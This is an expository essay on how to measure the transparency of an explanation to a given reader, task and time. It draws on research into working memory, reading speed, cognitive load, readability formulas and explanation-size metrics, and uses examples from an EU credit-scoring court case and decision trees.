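# How to measure the transparency of an explanation to its reader

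## What does it mean for an explanation to be transparent to its reader?

An explanation is a text, diagram, set of rules or argument that someone gives a reader to show why or how something is so. Examples include a doctor's account of a diagnosis, a proof in a mathematics journal, and a bank's letter about a loan it has turned down. The transparency of an explanation is how readily a given reader can understand its content, within a given time and for a given task. A correct explanation can still have low transparency, as a proof often does for readers outside its field.

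Much recent work on transparency comes from machine learning, where programs derive rules from data, often ones that nobody can follow. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to present something to a human in understandable terms. They found more than 20,000 publications on interpretability from the preceding five years, but little agreement on what the term meant or how to test whether something was interpretable.

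"Transparency" also has several definitions. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, tabulated seven, ranging from disclosing how a company collects data to disclosing what another laboratory would need to reproduce a result. Most of the seven concern what an organisation reveals. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, object that this is only openness, since an organisation can open its documents to everyone and stay opaque to readers who find them incoherent. They consider a thing transparent to an audience when relevant and understandable information about it is available to that audience and sufficient for the audience's purpose. Explanations help to make things transparent in this sense. How understandable one explanation is to one reader is a narrower question, and several related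 properties are easy to confuse with it.

### Transparency and its neighbours

The behaviour of a simple system can have an opaque explanation. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off, in which every cell switches or stays as it is at each step depending on how many of its neighbours are on. A child can learn the rules in a few minutes, but explaining a regularity in the grid's behaviour might require analysing a particular pattern of 250 cells. This example comes from *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep AI systems from acting against human interests. By contrast, a neural network with billions of internal numbers may refuse a loan for a reason that fits on one line, such as that the applicant left the income box empty.

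Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the thing it explains. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it for language-processing models as accuracy to the model's true reasoning process, and they want researchers to test for it separately from everything else. A decision tree, which is a branching series of questions that ends in a verdict, shows why. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, describes a tree forty levels deep that explains a more complicated model. If an analyst cuts away everything below the tenth level, a person may be able to follow the tree, but it matches the model less closely. Herman associates the word "transparency" with the full tree, because it holds more information about the model's inner workings. Under the definition above, however, the shorter tree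 is more transparent. Readers of this literature therefore have to check which of these two meanings each author intends.

Measuring faithfulness is a separate, unsolved problem. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, and the results vary between tasks and models, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds that the choice of test must itself be justified, partly by the purpose of the explanation, and works through the example of notices that banks send to people they turn down. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers' opinions can't help measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Transparency is different because it is a relation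 between an explanation and a reader.

Completeness is how much of the relevant story an explanation covers. "The train was late because a signal failed" is true and clear, but it leaves out why the signal failed. A log of every operation a computer performed to calculate a tax bill omits nothing, but hardly anyone could read it. Weller (2017) treats completeness as part of faithfulness, by analogy with telling the whole truth, and concedes that a more faithful explanation may be harder for its audience to understand. It seems better to separate completeness from faithfulness, because ordinary explanations are nearly always partial. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) relays an argument that, for most tasks, people's explanations are necessarily incomplete.

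Persuasiveness, or plausibility, is how convincing a reader finds an explanation. Psychology experiments show that it can vary independently of whether the explanation is true. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes one experiment in which people preferred an explanation with a single clause to one that joined several, even when the joint explanation was more probable, and another in which presenting an explanation for a claim made people think the claim more likely. A literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), lists the related hypothesis that people will believe explanations are good despite flaws or gaps in the reasoning. Readers can also understand an explanation without finding it convincing, as when a sceptic follows an astrologer's account of a failed marriage but believes none of it.

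The confusion can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to reflect the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, she may be worse off than if it were unconvincing, faithful, or both, however easy it is to read.

### A reader, a task and a time

In *Audience-centric Explanations*, Sabien (2016) asks readers to imagine explaining natural selection to a kindergartener, a sixth grader and a college freshman with the same words and diagrams. One might find the explanation concise, another might find it rambling, and the third might be lost. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a specialist may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts she already knows to a smaller one she finds opaque, so expertise does not simply make a reader more tolerant of everything.

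What makes an explanation transparent depends on the reader's task, even for the same reader. A lawyer who wants to know why a lender rejected one client needs the reasons for that decision. If she suspects the lender of discriminating against a whole group, she needs the general pattern, and even an excellent explanation of the single case will be of little use. The time available also matters. A clinician at the bedside has to grasp an explanation quickly, while a scientist studying a large data set may have hours or days. Definitions of simulatability (how well a reader can predict or reproduce the behaviour of the thing explained) tend to include a time limit. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* gives one definition that specifies "a reasonable amount of time" and another that allows a few hours of study.

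Philosophers of science reached much the same list by defining opacity. Hayes and colleagues quote Paul Humphreys, who calls a process opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements (those that bear on knowing how it works). Opacity in this sense depends on the reader and the time. Claus Beisbart replied that what counts as relevant depends on the aims of the inquiry, and so on the reader's task. He also put more emphasis on how difficult it is to find out how a process works than on what someone happens to know, and he used the average scientist as his standard reader.

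A measure of transparency has to be a function T(E, r, k, t) of the explanation E, the reader r, the task k and the time allowed t. A comparison of two explanations is fair only when r, k and t are the same for both, because changing any one of them can reverse the order of the scores. For example, a drug might have a one-page leaflet and a forty-page trial report. The leaflet is much more useful to a patient who has two minutes to find out whether to take the pill with food. A pharmacologist with a free afternoon, who has to decide whether the dose is safe for people with kidney disease, may not be able to do this from the leaflet but may do well with the report.

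### Terms for amount and for memory

Some ways to score an explanation start from how much it contains, and they borrow terms from information theory and the psychology of memory.

A bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. A fair coin toss yields one bit. Finding out which of eight equally likely doors hides a prize takes three such questions, so it yields three bits. In general, an outcome with probability p yields log₂(1/p) bits.

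The description length of something is the number of symbols or bits in its shortest statement in a fixed language. A hundred digits that repeat 01 have a short description ("01, fifty times"), but a hundred digits with no pattern have none much shorter than the digits themselves. When the language is a programming language, mathematicians call the description length of a string its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. No procedure can compute it for every string. ARC estimates that the rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits. Writing down a pattern of 250 cells, each on or off, can take up to 250 bits, not counting any explanation of what the pattern does.

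Working memory is the small store that holds material while a person reasons with it, and cognitive load is the demand a task makes on that store. Kushwaha, Srinivasa Ragavan and Roy (2025), in *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability*, treat memory cost as one of six dimensions of understandability, along with others such as logical consistency and how well the parts of a text or program fit together. They say memory cost depends on how many elements an explanation has and how those elements connect. In a computer program, for example, it increases with the distance between the line that defines a function and the line that uses it, because the reader must remember the definition or go back to find it.

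A chunk is a group of items that a reader handles in memory as one unit. Experienced players of the Game of Life remember a "glider", a small shape that travels across the grid, as one thing, while a newcomer sees five separate cells. In a medical example from Doshi-Velez and Kim, "neurological disorder" can stand for a whole collection of diseases if the reader knows which diseases belong to it. The number of chunks in a text therefore depends on what the reader has already learned, whereas the number of bits in a fixed text, under a fixed code, is the same for every reader.

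### Two cases that call for a measure

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract at €10 a month because of an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told her that it had calculated her score by giving equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this did not enable her to understand how the score had come about. The agency's statement is easy to understand, but it leaves out too much. It may also have been unfaithful to the actual assessment, since the information she received showed very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had marked her as not creditworthy.

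A second Austrian court had to enforce that ruling and appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert asked for her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's own, so that she could check the explanation. The Austrian court then asked the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg what the law requires.

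In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of all the steps would satisfy this right. A company may still provide a formula, but not as the whole explanation. The Court added that the complexity of the operations does not excuse a company from explaining them. It suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

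The ruling gives no way, such as a set length or a test of comprehension, to tell when an explanation is "sufficiently concise and intelligible". According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court does not decide the dispute itself, so the court in Vienna must judge whether an explanation meets that standard.

ARC's case is at the far end of the scale. ARC hopes to find formal arguments for why a trained model behaves as it does, specific enough to separate different causes of the same behaviour. For example, a model might predict that a smiling face will appear on a camera because it predicts either that a person will stand there or that someone will tamper with the camera, and a good explanation would distinguish the two. To show how large such arguments could be, ARC gives the example of GPT-3, a language model with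 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One might hope to explain even a simple behaviour, such as a correlation between the words "happy" and "smile", with an argument that needs at most 175 billion parameters. ARC calls this "much too large for a human to understand". Reading one parameter a second without sleeping would take a person about 5,500 years. ARC also doubts that this limit holds in general, and gives the Game of Life as a counterexample.

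This is not a defect for ARC's purposes, since ARC plans to have a computer search for the explanation and regards one that humans can comprehend as a considerably harder goal. It is also obvious without any measurement that a human reader can't take in 175 billion numbers. The court in Vienna has a harder question to decide. Suppose the agency offers CK either one page that names six factors or three pages with twenty factors and the exact cut-offs. The longer version is more complete, but without a scale to settle the question, two sensible judges might disagree indefinitely about whether a customer who wants to contest a refusal can still take it in.

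Four kinds of scale are available. Volume measures count the words, rules, steps, chunks or bits in an explanation. Performance measures score what readers can do after reading it, such as predict what the explained system will do with a new case. Self-report measures record how well readers think they have understood, or which of two explanations they find better. Checkability measures score how easily a reader can find out whether the explanation is right, which is close to the "epistemic legibility" that *limits to legibility* discusses.

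## How much can a reader hold in mind and take in?

Counting the words or rules in an explanation is useful mainly because readers can absorb only so many. A reader can hold only a few things in mind at once, reads a limited number of words a minute, and will spend only so much time on an explanation. These limits have different units, and an explanation can fall within one but exceed another. For example, a dense sentence might take five seconds to read but contain more than anyone can hold in mind at once.

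### Seven items, or four

The best-known estimate of how much people can hold in mind at once comes from a lecture by the American psychologist George Miller. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) compared two kinds of experiment in which the number seven recurred. In one kind, people identified a single stimulus, such as a musical tone, by giving it a number. Listeners never confused the tones when there were only two or three, often did when there were five or more, and made many mistakes with fourteen. However many tones there were, the listeners' answers conveyed at most about 2.5 bits, enough to tell about six tones apart. The limits for loudness, saltiness and the size of squares were similar.

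In the other kind of experiment, people heard a list and repeated it. The limit on what they could repeat was closer to a fixed number of items, which Miller called chunks, than to a fixed number of bits. Miller had at first expected a number of bits here too. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, which carry about 3.3 bits each, or about 23 in total. A word picked at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so a 23-bit limit would allow only two or three words. When a researcher named Hayes ran the experiment, people could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits, and about five such words, which carry about 50, so the limit could not be a fixed number of bits.

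People can get round the limit by regrouping what they hear, which Miller called recoding. The eighteen binary digits 101000100111001110 are too many to repeat after one hearing, but someone who has learned a number for each possible group of three can remember them as 5, 0, 4, 7, 1, 6. Sidney Smith taught such schemes to twenty people, who studied them for five or ten minutes. Their spans for binary digits increased in every case, though by less than he had hoped, apparently because they lost part of the next group while still translating the last one. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about forty binary digits.

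Chunks are hard to count because they depend on what each reader has learned and because it isn't always clear what counts as one. Miller admitted that the term was vague. The five words that people remembered were also about fifteen speech sounds, and he relied only on intuition when he treated the words as the units. *Which brain mechanism cannot count beyond four?* (2001) defines chunks more exactly, as collections of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with other chunks.

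Miller suspected that the appearance of the number seven in such different experiments was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, treats seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and argues from a wide variety of data that the real limit is three to five chunks. People do better than this when they can group the items or rehearse them silently, which may be why the older figure was higher.

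Psychologists disagree about what sort of limit this is. Some think that people divide a limited resource among all the items in working memory, rather than filling a fixed number of places, so they remember each item less precisely as the number grows. Miller had seen something similar in judgements of tones. Listeners who judged both pitch and loudness conveyed 3.1 bits in total, although the results for each judged separately added up to 4.8 bits. Cowan also reports that some researchers doubt whether people have a separate short-term store. He raises the possibility that attention can hold only a limited number of chunks, while other temporary stores lose their contents with time.

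The dispute has limited importance for explanations, because on any of these views a reader will do worse with ten unfamiliar items than with three. But it is a reason to doubt rules of thumb such as "no more than four parts", which treat four as a sharp limit for everyone.

### How fast a reader takes in text

Reading speed is easier to measure, although for decades psychologists overestimated it, usually at about 300 words a minute. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. They read fiction a little faster, at 260, because its words are shorter. Children, old adults and people who read English as a second language are slower.

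Some older estimates of reading speed came from short, easy passages. In one test, university students read thirty-word paragraphs at a sixth-grade level for under two minutes and averaged 309 words a minute. In a ten-minute test with the same format but harder paragraphs, the average was 212. Reading an explanation of an unfamiliar subject is probably more like the harder test.

Eye movements also limit reading speed. In a rough calculation that Brysbaert takes from Seidenberg, another reading researcher, the eyes pause about four times a second and take in about seven letters each time. This gives 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words if each word takes up five letters and a space. Brysbaert also cites a review of speed reading, which concluded that people cannot read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

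Brysbaert finds no evidence that people shift between different speeds for different purposes, apart from the difference between reading and scanning. The reading researcher Carver thought that they had five speeds, from 138 words a minute when memorising to 650 when searching for a particular word. Even without such shifts, 238 words a minute is only an average over many kinds of text, and someone who stops to work out a difficult step will take longer.

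### Ten bits a second

The speed of intake can also be measured in bits per second, which allows comparisons between very different activities. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, claim that almost every kind of human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. An advanced typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters.

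Slow fingers might explain the result for typing, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people take in information before acting on it. One competitor inspected a scrambled Rubik's Cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits a second. By comparison, the colour-sensing cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

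Zheng and Meister argue that many people greatly overestimate how much they take in, for instance when they look at a detailed scene. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and people assume that the rest is equally clear. They add that people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one, and people at a party follow one conversation although they hear many. Readers presumably also struggle to follow an explanation that develops two arguments at once.

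Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, describes the estimate of 10 bits a second as the amount of uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove each second, which covers less than the phrase "speed of thought" suggests. When someone types, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. Jiang also points out that a short sentence can convey a lot between people who share a language, a history and a situation, because it draws on what the listener already knows. A reader might therefore gain a lot of understanding from few bits.

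The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), he and Pruszynski argue in a published comment that the unconscious control of movement carries most of a person's information throughput. But Sauerbrei called the argument for the estimate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and following an explanation is a conscious task, so his objection doesn't raise the estimate for readers.

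A more serious problem for timing a reader is that the rate varies with the activity. Zheng and Meister's own table gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, put the capacity of cognitive control, the processes that select and prioritise information for the conscious mind, at only 3 to 4 bits a second. Brysbaert's average reader takes in about 20 bits a second, assuming five characters a word and one bit a character. That is twice the headline figure but still below the table's range for reading. All of these rates are tiny beside what the senses supply, but they differ too much to predict how long a page will take, so it is simpler to count words.

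### Twenty-one minutes

At 238 words a minute, a 5,000-word explanation takes 21 minutes to read once. A reader at 175 words a minute needs nearly 29 minutes, and one at 300 needs just under 17.

Readers may not spend that long. The time they give to an explanation depends on what is at stake for them and what else they have to do, so it varies far more than reading speed does. When The Psychologist magazine reported on Brysbaert's manuscript, it advised readers to set aside about 80 minutes for the 19,000 words, but presumably many did not set aside that much time. Multiplying the available time by the reading speed gives the number of words a person can read. A patient with two minutes can read about 480 words of a leaflet. A customer who gives five minutes to a letter from the bank can read about 1,200 words and will have to skip some of a longer letter.

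The budget measures only how much text a reader can get through. Suppose one 5,000-word text explains how to care for a hundred garden plants, with fifty words on each. Another of the same length explains why a bridge collapsed, and its conclusion depends on six findings from six different pages. Both take 21 minutes to read. A gardener who follows the instructions as she reads can forget each plant when she moves on to the next, but a reader who wants to understand why the bridge fell has to hold all six findings in mind at once by the end.

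Reading time is the number of words divided by the reading speed, and neither depends on how the statements relate to each other. Reading the account of the bridge at half speed would take 42 minutes, and the reader would still have six findings to combine. However, the reader can take more time and hold less in memory by turning back to earlier pages or writing the findings down.

### Things a reader has to consider together

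In *How many variables can humans process?*, Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005) tested how many connected things people can reason about. They used graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another, so nobody can work out the pattern by considering one variable at a time. For example, if coffee keeps older people awake longer than younger people, coffee and age interact. If that age difference is larger in the evening than at midday, time of day is a third interacting variable. If it is larger in the evening for women but not for men, sex is a fourth.

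Halford and colleagues gave participants bar graphs with incomplete descriptions of the interactions between variables, and asked them to complete the descriptions to match the graphs. The participants were 30 academics, according to a news release from the University of Queensland (2005). Their accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The researchers concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

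The sample was only thirty academics, who are probably more used to graphs than most people, so the limit for a general audience may be lower. This four may also not be the same limit as Cowan's, because Cowan counted chunks that people can hold, while Halford and colleagues counted variables that people can relate to one another. Miller's experience with the number seven is another reason for caution about equating the two.

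The task was also unusual because participants had little opportunity to break it into smaller parts, as readers of an explanation often can. A recipe can have twenty ingredients without straining the cook's memory, because the cook deals with them one at a time.

John Sweller, an Australian educational psychologist, made this difference central to cognitive load theory, which he began developing in the 1980s. The theory attributes much of the load on working memory to what Sweller calls element interactivity, which means that a learner has to consider several elements together because each makes sense only in relation to the others. A student can learn fifty German nouns one at a time, which is a lot of work overall but little at any one moment. Putting six words in the right order in a German sentence involves fewer elements, but the student has to consider them all at once because the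 place of each word depends on the others.

Sweller also separates intrinsic load, which comes from the subject matter, from extraneous load, which comes from its presentation. If a diagram of an engine has numbered parts and the names are on the next page, the reader has to remember each number while she looks for the name. Writing the names on the diagram removes this extraneous load but not the intrinsic load of understanding the engine. Intrinsic load is harder to reduce without leaving something out or teaching the reader something first.

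Two explanations with the same number of elements can differ greatly in how much the reader must keep in mind. Suppose a lender considers six yes-or-no facts about each applicant. Under a points system, each "yes" adds ten points and the lender accepts anyone who has forty. A rejected applicant can go down the list keeping only a running total in her head, and she can see that one more "yes" would bring her ten points closer. Now suppose instead that a steady job counts only for applicants under thirty, unless they own a home, in which case it counts only if they have no other loan, with similar conditions for the remaining facts. This explanation also uses six facts, but to work out what a steady job would do for her, the applicant has to keep several of the others in mind at once. The points system can be written down as six weights and a threshold, but if the six facts can interact in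 every possible way, a full statement of the rule may need a table with 2⁶ = 64 rows.

In the choice imagined earlier, CK, the Austrian customer, could get one page that names six factors or three pages that give twenty factors with exact cut-offs. If the twenty factors simply add up while the six interact, she may find the longer version easier to use. A court could not tell from the number of factors alone which version she could follow.

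Cognitive load theory does not provide a ready-made scale, though. What counts as one element depends on what the reader already knows, and guidance that helps beginners can even hinder experts (the expertise reversal effect). Researchers often estimate load by asking people afterwards how much effort a task took. An analyst who decides how many elements a text has only after seeing how readers did can make the theory fit any result. To test it properly, she would have to specify the elements, and what her readers know, before anyone reads the text.

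### Readers who remember everything

Issa Rice observes in *Unbounded working memory assumption in explanations* that many explanations are written as if the reader effortlessly remembers everything that came earlier. These explanations are easier to write, because the writer has already absorbed the concepts and sees no need to manage anyone's memory. They also have a cleaner outline, since nothing interrupts the order of the ideas. But they leave the reader to manage the limits of working memory alone. Rice suggests that this may be one cause of the illusion of transparency, in which people overestimate how well others understand them.

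Rice's note is short and reports no experiment, but the problem is easy to recognise in mathematics, where the last line of a proof may depend on a definition from ten pages earlier. If the writer repeats the definition, in twenty words, just before the reader needs it, the proof takes about five seconds longer to read at an average speed, but the reader doesn't have to remember the definition or go back to look for it. The repetition makes the proof longer but more transparent, so word count alone is not a good measure of transparency.

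## How can the amount of information in an explanation be counted?

The simplest way to measure the amount of information in an explanation is to count its words, which requires no readers and takes a computer almost no time. Using this measure means assuming that every word takes the reader about the same effort. Other measures count rules, questions, bytes or bits, and each relies on a different assumption about what takes readers effort.

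### Words and sentences

Word counts are often given as reading times. In *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025) scored the explanations a robot gives for preferring one plan to another. In their example, a person asks for a drink and the robot compares a plan to bring tea with a plan to bring cola. Its explanation is about 80 words long and uses thirteen stored facts, including that tea has a cost of 27 and cola a cost of 59. The researchers estimated how long people need to take in an explanation by dividing its word count by 160 words a minute for listening and 400 for silent reading. The 80 words would therefore take 30 seconds to hear and 12 to read, although reading them would take 20 seconds at Brysbaert's average speed.

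On thirty pairs of plans, their program produced shorter explanations than an older program did. The test involved no human readers, and because the pace is constant, the interaction time is proportional to the word count. "The robot will bring tea because it costs 27 and cola would cost 59" has fourteen words and would score even better. It leaves out the order of the robot's movements, which an engineer might need even though someone who only wants a drink would not.

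Readability formulas go a little further, because they treat some words and sentences as harder than others. The best known is the reading-ease formula that Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means an easier text. Plain English scores between 60 and 70, and academic prose often scores below 30. The Dale–Chall formula, which Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues applied to their robot's explanations, also uses sentence length but replaces syllables with the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 common ones. They preferred it because they thought a word's familiarity was a better sign of difficulty than its length, though the other formulas they tried gave similar results.

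Sentences that these formulas misjudge are easy to find. "Refrigerate immediately after opening" has fourteen syllables in four words and gets a Flesch score of about −93, but shoppers have no trouble with it. "A set is open if each point in it lies in a ball that lies in the set" scores 99, which is very easy, because only one of its words has more than one syllable. Yet it is a definition from university mathematics, and most people would have no idea what it was for. Flesch meant his formula for samples of about a hundred words, where such extremes tend to even out, but the score still doesn't depend on what the words mean or who is reading them.

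Across a large collection of texts, long words and long sentences tend to go with difficult material, but that doesn't mean they cause the difficulty. In *Testing a Readable Writing Approach to Text Revision* (1982), Thomas Duffy and Paula Kabance rewrote passages with more common words and shorter sentences. A readability formula rated the new versions as much easier, but readers understood them little or no better than the old ones.

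One likely reason is that shortening a sentence can remove the words that connect its parts. "The pump failed because the valve stuck" scores 103. "The pump failed. The valve stuck" scores 119, but it omits "because", often the most important word in an explanation, so the reader has to guess which event caused the other.

### Rules, conditions and features

Many explanations of machine-learned models are sets of rules or lists of influential facts, so researchers measure their size by counting the rules or facts. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,459 papers and kept 362 that had proposed a way to score such explanations without human subjects. They sorted the scores into 41 groups. Explanation size was the third largest group, with 51 papers, after comparisons with a known right answer (119 papers) and tests that alter the model's input to check whether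 the explanation identified what matters (75 papers).

Of the 51 papers on size, 21 count rules or the conditions within them, and 11 measure a decision tree's depth or count its questions or outcomes. Another 14 count features, the facts about a case that a model uses, such as an applicant's age or income. Two use file size. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest counting words or sentences for explanations in ordinary prose, but they record no paper in their collection that did so.

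Even a simple count of conditions requires choosing between the total, the average per rule and the maximum in any one rule, all of which researchers have used. Suppose one set of ten rules has two conditions in each, and another has nine rules with one condition each and a tenth with eleven. Both sets contain twenty conditions and average two per rule, but the longest rule has two conditions in the first set and eleven in the second. A reader whose case falls under the eleven-condition rule would be much better off with the first set.

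Counting features has a similar weakness. Many explanations give each feature a weight that shows how much it affected a decision. If four features have a weight of 25% each, the reader has to think about all four. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, she can mostly ignore those three, but the count is still four. Some researchers therefore use entropy, which treats each weight as a probability p and takes the average of log₂(1/p), weighted by p. Entropy is 2 bits for the equal weights and about 0.24 bits for the unequal ones. This measure assumes that readers attend to features in proportion to their weights, but a rejected applicant may care most about her postcode even if its weight is only 1%.

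Another 25 papers measure the size of explanations that list the changes that would reverse a decision. The Court of Justice suggested that this type of explanation might be enough for CK. One can count how many facts would have to change, or measure by how much. Suppose an applicant would qualify for a loan if she earned €900 more a month, or if she earned €200 more and closed a credit card. The first explanation lists fewer changes, but the second requires a smaller change in income. The second may be more useful to her, since she can probably close a credit card quickly.

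Dembinsky and colleagues justify these counts by citing Miller on the limits of human memory. But most of the counts grow steadily with size and have no threshold above which an explanation is too large. One exception in their collection is a score of max(0, n − k), where n is the size of the explanation and k is an allowance. If k is four, explanations with three or four rules score zero, while one with ten rules scores six. This score fits the idea of limited memory better than a plain count does, as long as someone can justify k for the intended reader.

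The reviewers regard all the size scores as stand-ins, useful because they are easy to compute and need no experiment. They think these scores can't replace asking people whether an explanation is accessible or helpful. They also worry about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. Some explanation-generating programs already optimise the scores that researchers later use to judge the explanations, much as a writer might split sentences to improve a readability score.

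### Chunks

All of these counts use the units of the explanation's format. A rule the program prints counts as one unit, even if a reader doesn't think of it that way. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose counting "cognitive chunks" instead, which they define as the basic units of an explanation. These might be raw facts, ideas built from several facts, or prototypes, which are typical examples that stand for a whole class.

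Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that the number of chunks in an explanation may mean little without their form. A doctor's explanation might compare a patient with three earlier patients, or it might list three symptoms. Each explanation has three chunks, but an earlier patient's case contains far more information than a symptom, and whether people can handle as many cases as symptoms is an open question. For the same reason, they ask how anyone could compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes.

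How the chunks are arranged may matter too. An explanation can define a new unit and then use it, which limits how much the reader has to process at once. For example, a tax guide might define a "small business" by four conditions on the first page and then use the phrase thirty times. Expanding the phrase every time would give a count of 120 conditions, but a reader who has learned the definition handles only one chunk per use.

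Doshi-Velez and Kim offer these ideas as hypotheses to test in cheap experiments on simplified tasks. They give no procedure for dividing a text into chunks, so two analysts could find different numbers of chunks in the same tax guide. Counting chunks comes closest to measuring what psychologists think working memory holds, but it is the hardest of these counts to carry out.

### Two trees with three questions each

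A decision tree is a good test of the different ways of counting information because its parts are easy to identify. Suppose two shops use the same three questions to decide what to give customers who return something.

The first shop uses tree A. The staff ask whether the item is unopened, and give a refund if it is. If not, they ask whether it is faulty, and replace it if it is. Otherwise they ask for a receipt, and give store credit if the customer has one and nothing if not. Half of the customers get a refund, a quarter get a replacement, an eighth get store credit, and an eighth get nothing.

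At the second shop, which uses tree B, the staff ask every customer two questions, the first being whether they have a receipt. Customers with a receipt get a refund if the item is unopened and a replacement if it isn't. Customers without one get store credit if the item is faulty and nothing if it isn't.

| Count | Tree A | Tree B | Smaller tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the whole tree | 3 | 3 | Neither |
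| Outcomes | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Average number of questions per customer | 1.75 | 2 | A |
| Largest number of questions per customer | 3 | 2 | B |
| Conditions, written as separate rules | 9 | 8 | B |
| Conditions, written as an ordered list | 3 | 4 | A |

The average for tree A is (½ × 1) + (¼ × 2) + (⅛ × 3) + (⅛ × 3) = 1.75. Written as separate rules, tree A needs one condition for a refund, two for a replacement and three for each of the other two outcomes, nine in total. Tree B needs two for each of its four outcomes, eight in total. In an ordered list, the reader stops at the first line that applies, so later lines don't have to repeat what earlier ones ruled out. Tree A then becomes "unopened, refund; otherwise faulty, replacement; otherwise receipt, credit; otherwise nothing", which has three conditions. Tree B needs four, because its first line must include both the receipt and the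 unopened item.

The counts differ because they suit different readers. A customer at the desk follows a single path through the tree, so only the number of questions on that path matters to her. A new employee has to learn the whole tree. Someone who looks up "store credit" on a printed sign needs a rule that makes sense by itself, even if that means repeating conditions. The last two rows also show that rewriting the policy in a different format can reverse the order of the scores without changing what the policy says.

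*Beyond Sparsity*, by Mike Wu and colleagues, uses the average path to try to train neural networks that people can follow. As *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* describes it, the method finds a decision tree that imitates the network and penalises the network if the tree needs many questions, on average, to reach an answer. The resulting networks performed much better than simple decision trees trained on the same task, but training took nearly twice as long. According to the discussion below the post, the tree and the network agree only about 85 to 90% of the time, so even a short, clear tree would give the reader the wrong account of one decision in every seven to ten.

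The average path also depends on how common each kind of return is. If one customer in eight brings back an unopened item and one in eight brings back an opened, faulty one, the average for tree A rises from 1.75 to 2.625 questions, and tree B now has the lower average. This happens even though tree A is the same and just as hard to learn as before. Anyone who reports an average path for an explanation therefore needs to say which cases it covers.

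### File size and description length

Bits and bytes can be used to compare a decision tree with a paragraph or a picture, because a computer can store all of them, whereas counts of rules and questions can't. The two papers in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues that use file size rely on the idea that an explanation with little in it compresses well. For example, a heatmap, which highlights the parts of a picture that influenced a model, makes a small file if it has one bright spot on a blank background and a large file if it has speckles everywhere.

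Compression software only finds the kinds of pattern that its designers planned for. An ordinary compressor finds no pattern in the first million digits of π and can't get them much below 415,000 bytes, although a program of a few lines can print them all. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a text, removes this dependence on particular software. It still depends on the programming language, but switching between two languages changes it by no more than a fixed amount, however long the text is. Mathematicians can usually ignore that amount because they study very long strings, but it could be larger than a one-page letter from a bank.

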